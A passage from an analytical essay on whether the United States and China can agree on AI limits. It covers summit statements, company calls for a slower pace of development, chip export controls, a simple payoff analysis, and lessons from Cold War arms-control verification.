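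The Chinese and US official accounts differ in emphasis. China's included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of guarding against safety risks. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he also told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

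At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate national policies and help poorer countries use AI. It could give China a large say in technical standards, but Li did not propose that it limit what Chinese developers build. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

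### Companies ask for a slower pace

In 2026, some of the people building AI went further than their governments in calling for limits on it. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Other calls for a slower pace that year included a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

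In an essay on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang had urged Trump in January 2025 to win "the AI War". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

These statements carry some weight because a slower pace could cost the companies money. But the only firm commitment Amodei and Altman made was to give evaluators access, which doesn't by itself slow development. Both also have to think about China. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk, while Altman, quoted by ABC News, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Evaluators in San Francisco can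 reassure Beijing about an American lab only if Beijing believes them, and no Chinese company has offered Washington the same access.

### Does denying chips help or hinder an agreement?

Amodei sees no contradiction between slowing AI development and denying China chips. He reasons that a large lead lets American companies spend time on safety without falling behind, and gives Washington something to trade. Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls in the Biden White House and had earlier negotiated nuclear arms control with Russia, accepts that China may put AI to use faster. But he told Mallaby that this advantage could not make up for an American lead of 18 to 24 months, and he expects the controls to have more effect as training requires more chips. On this view, Washington should negotiate later, from a stronger position.

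The opposing argument is that chip controls lower p, the confidence that the other side will hold back. When Washington tightens its rules three days before a summit, Chinese officials have reason to think it wants to win and will use any pause to get further ahead. They may then refuse to admit inspectors, who would learn where China's chips are and how few it has. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide chips, and push China to build a separate supply chain whose output outsiders can't easily count. In a Straits Times interview, Bessent treats competition and the military agreement as separate matters, promises tighter chip restrictions, and calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI.

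The payoff tables suggest that a lead would make the United States less willing to sign an agreement and China more willing. If the United States is certain it would win any race and there is no risk of disaster, racing gives it 4 and China 0, whatever China does. China would then gladly sign an agreement worth 3, but the United States would refuse. Chip controls would have given the United States leverage to get an agreement it no longer wanted. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, even a certain victory is worth only 1.2 to the United States, so it should still prefer an agreement. The case for using chip controls as leverage therefore depends on leaders in Washington thinking AI is dangerous enough to stop. Amodei thinks so, but Trump has given little sign of it.

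As the weaker side in AI, China may welcome limits that hold back the United States, or may suspect that they would make its own weakness permanent. Sarah Kreps, quoted by ABC News, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too highly as a means of competition to take "aggressive action together". But scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

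### What the nuclear treaties show

The Cold War shows that countries can pursue containment and arms control at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, while CoCom was restricting computer sales. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later went to Moscow to sign the first limits on nuclear missiles. The Toshiba scandal of 1987 didn't stop the two countries from agreeing that December to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. They reached agreements despite acts far more hostile than chip controls, which is evidence against the claim that such controls make agreement with China impossible.

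Pressure could delay a deal as well as produce one. When NATO began to deploy new missiles in Western Europe in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks for more than a year. The 1987 treaty eliminated those missiles and the Soviet ones they were meant to match, so the deployment probably gave Washington leverage. But the treaty also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on arms. And the first missile limits had come only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, when neither side could expect to win by building more. This is a problem for the argument that Washington should wait to negotiate until its lead in AI is overwhelming.

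Checking compliance was also difficult in Cold War arms control. The test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, partly because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three. The missile limits of 1972 relied on satellites, which could count silos without on-site inspections. In the same year the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections at all, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Limits on AI would be easier to check if they applied to huge data centres, which are visible like missile silos, than if they applied to algorithms or small clusters, which could be hidden like germ laboratories.

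The comparison with Cold War arms control is weakest on what a treaty would limit. CoCom withheld computers and machine tools, while the arms treaties limited missiles, so the Soviet Union could accept the limits with the embargo still in place. An AI treaty might limit the same chips that the United States withholds from China. If it froze each country's total computing power, China would have to accept roughly a seventh of what the United States has. If it set equal totals, the United States would have to switch off most of its data centres or help China equip its own. A cap on the computing power used in a single training run would be easier to negotiate, because companies in both countries can already exceed any limit that has been seriously proposed, so both countries would have to give something up.
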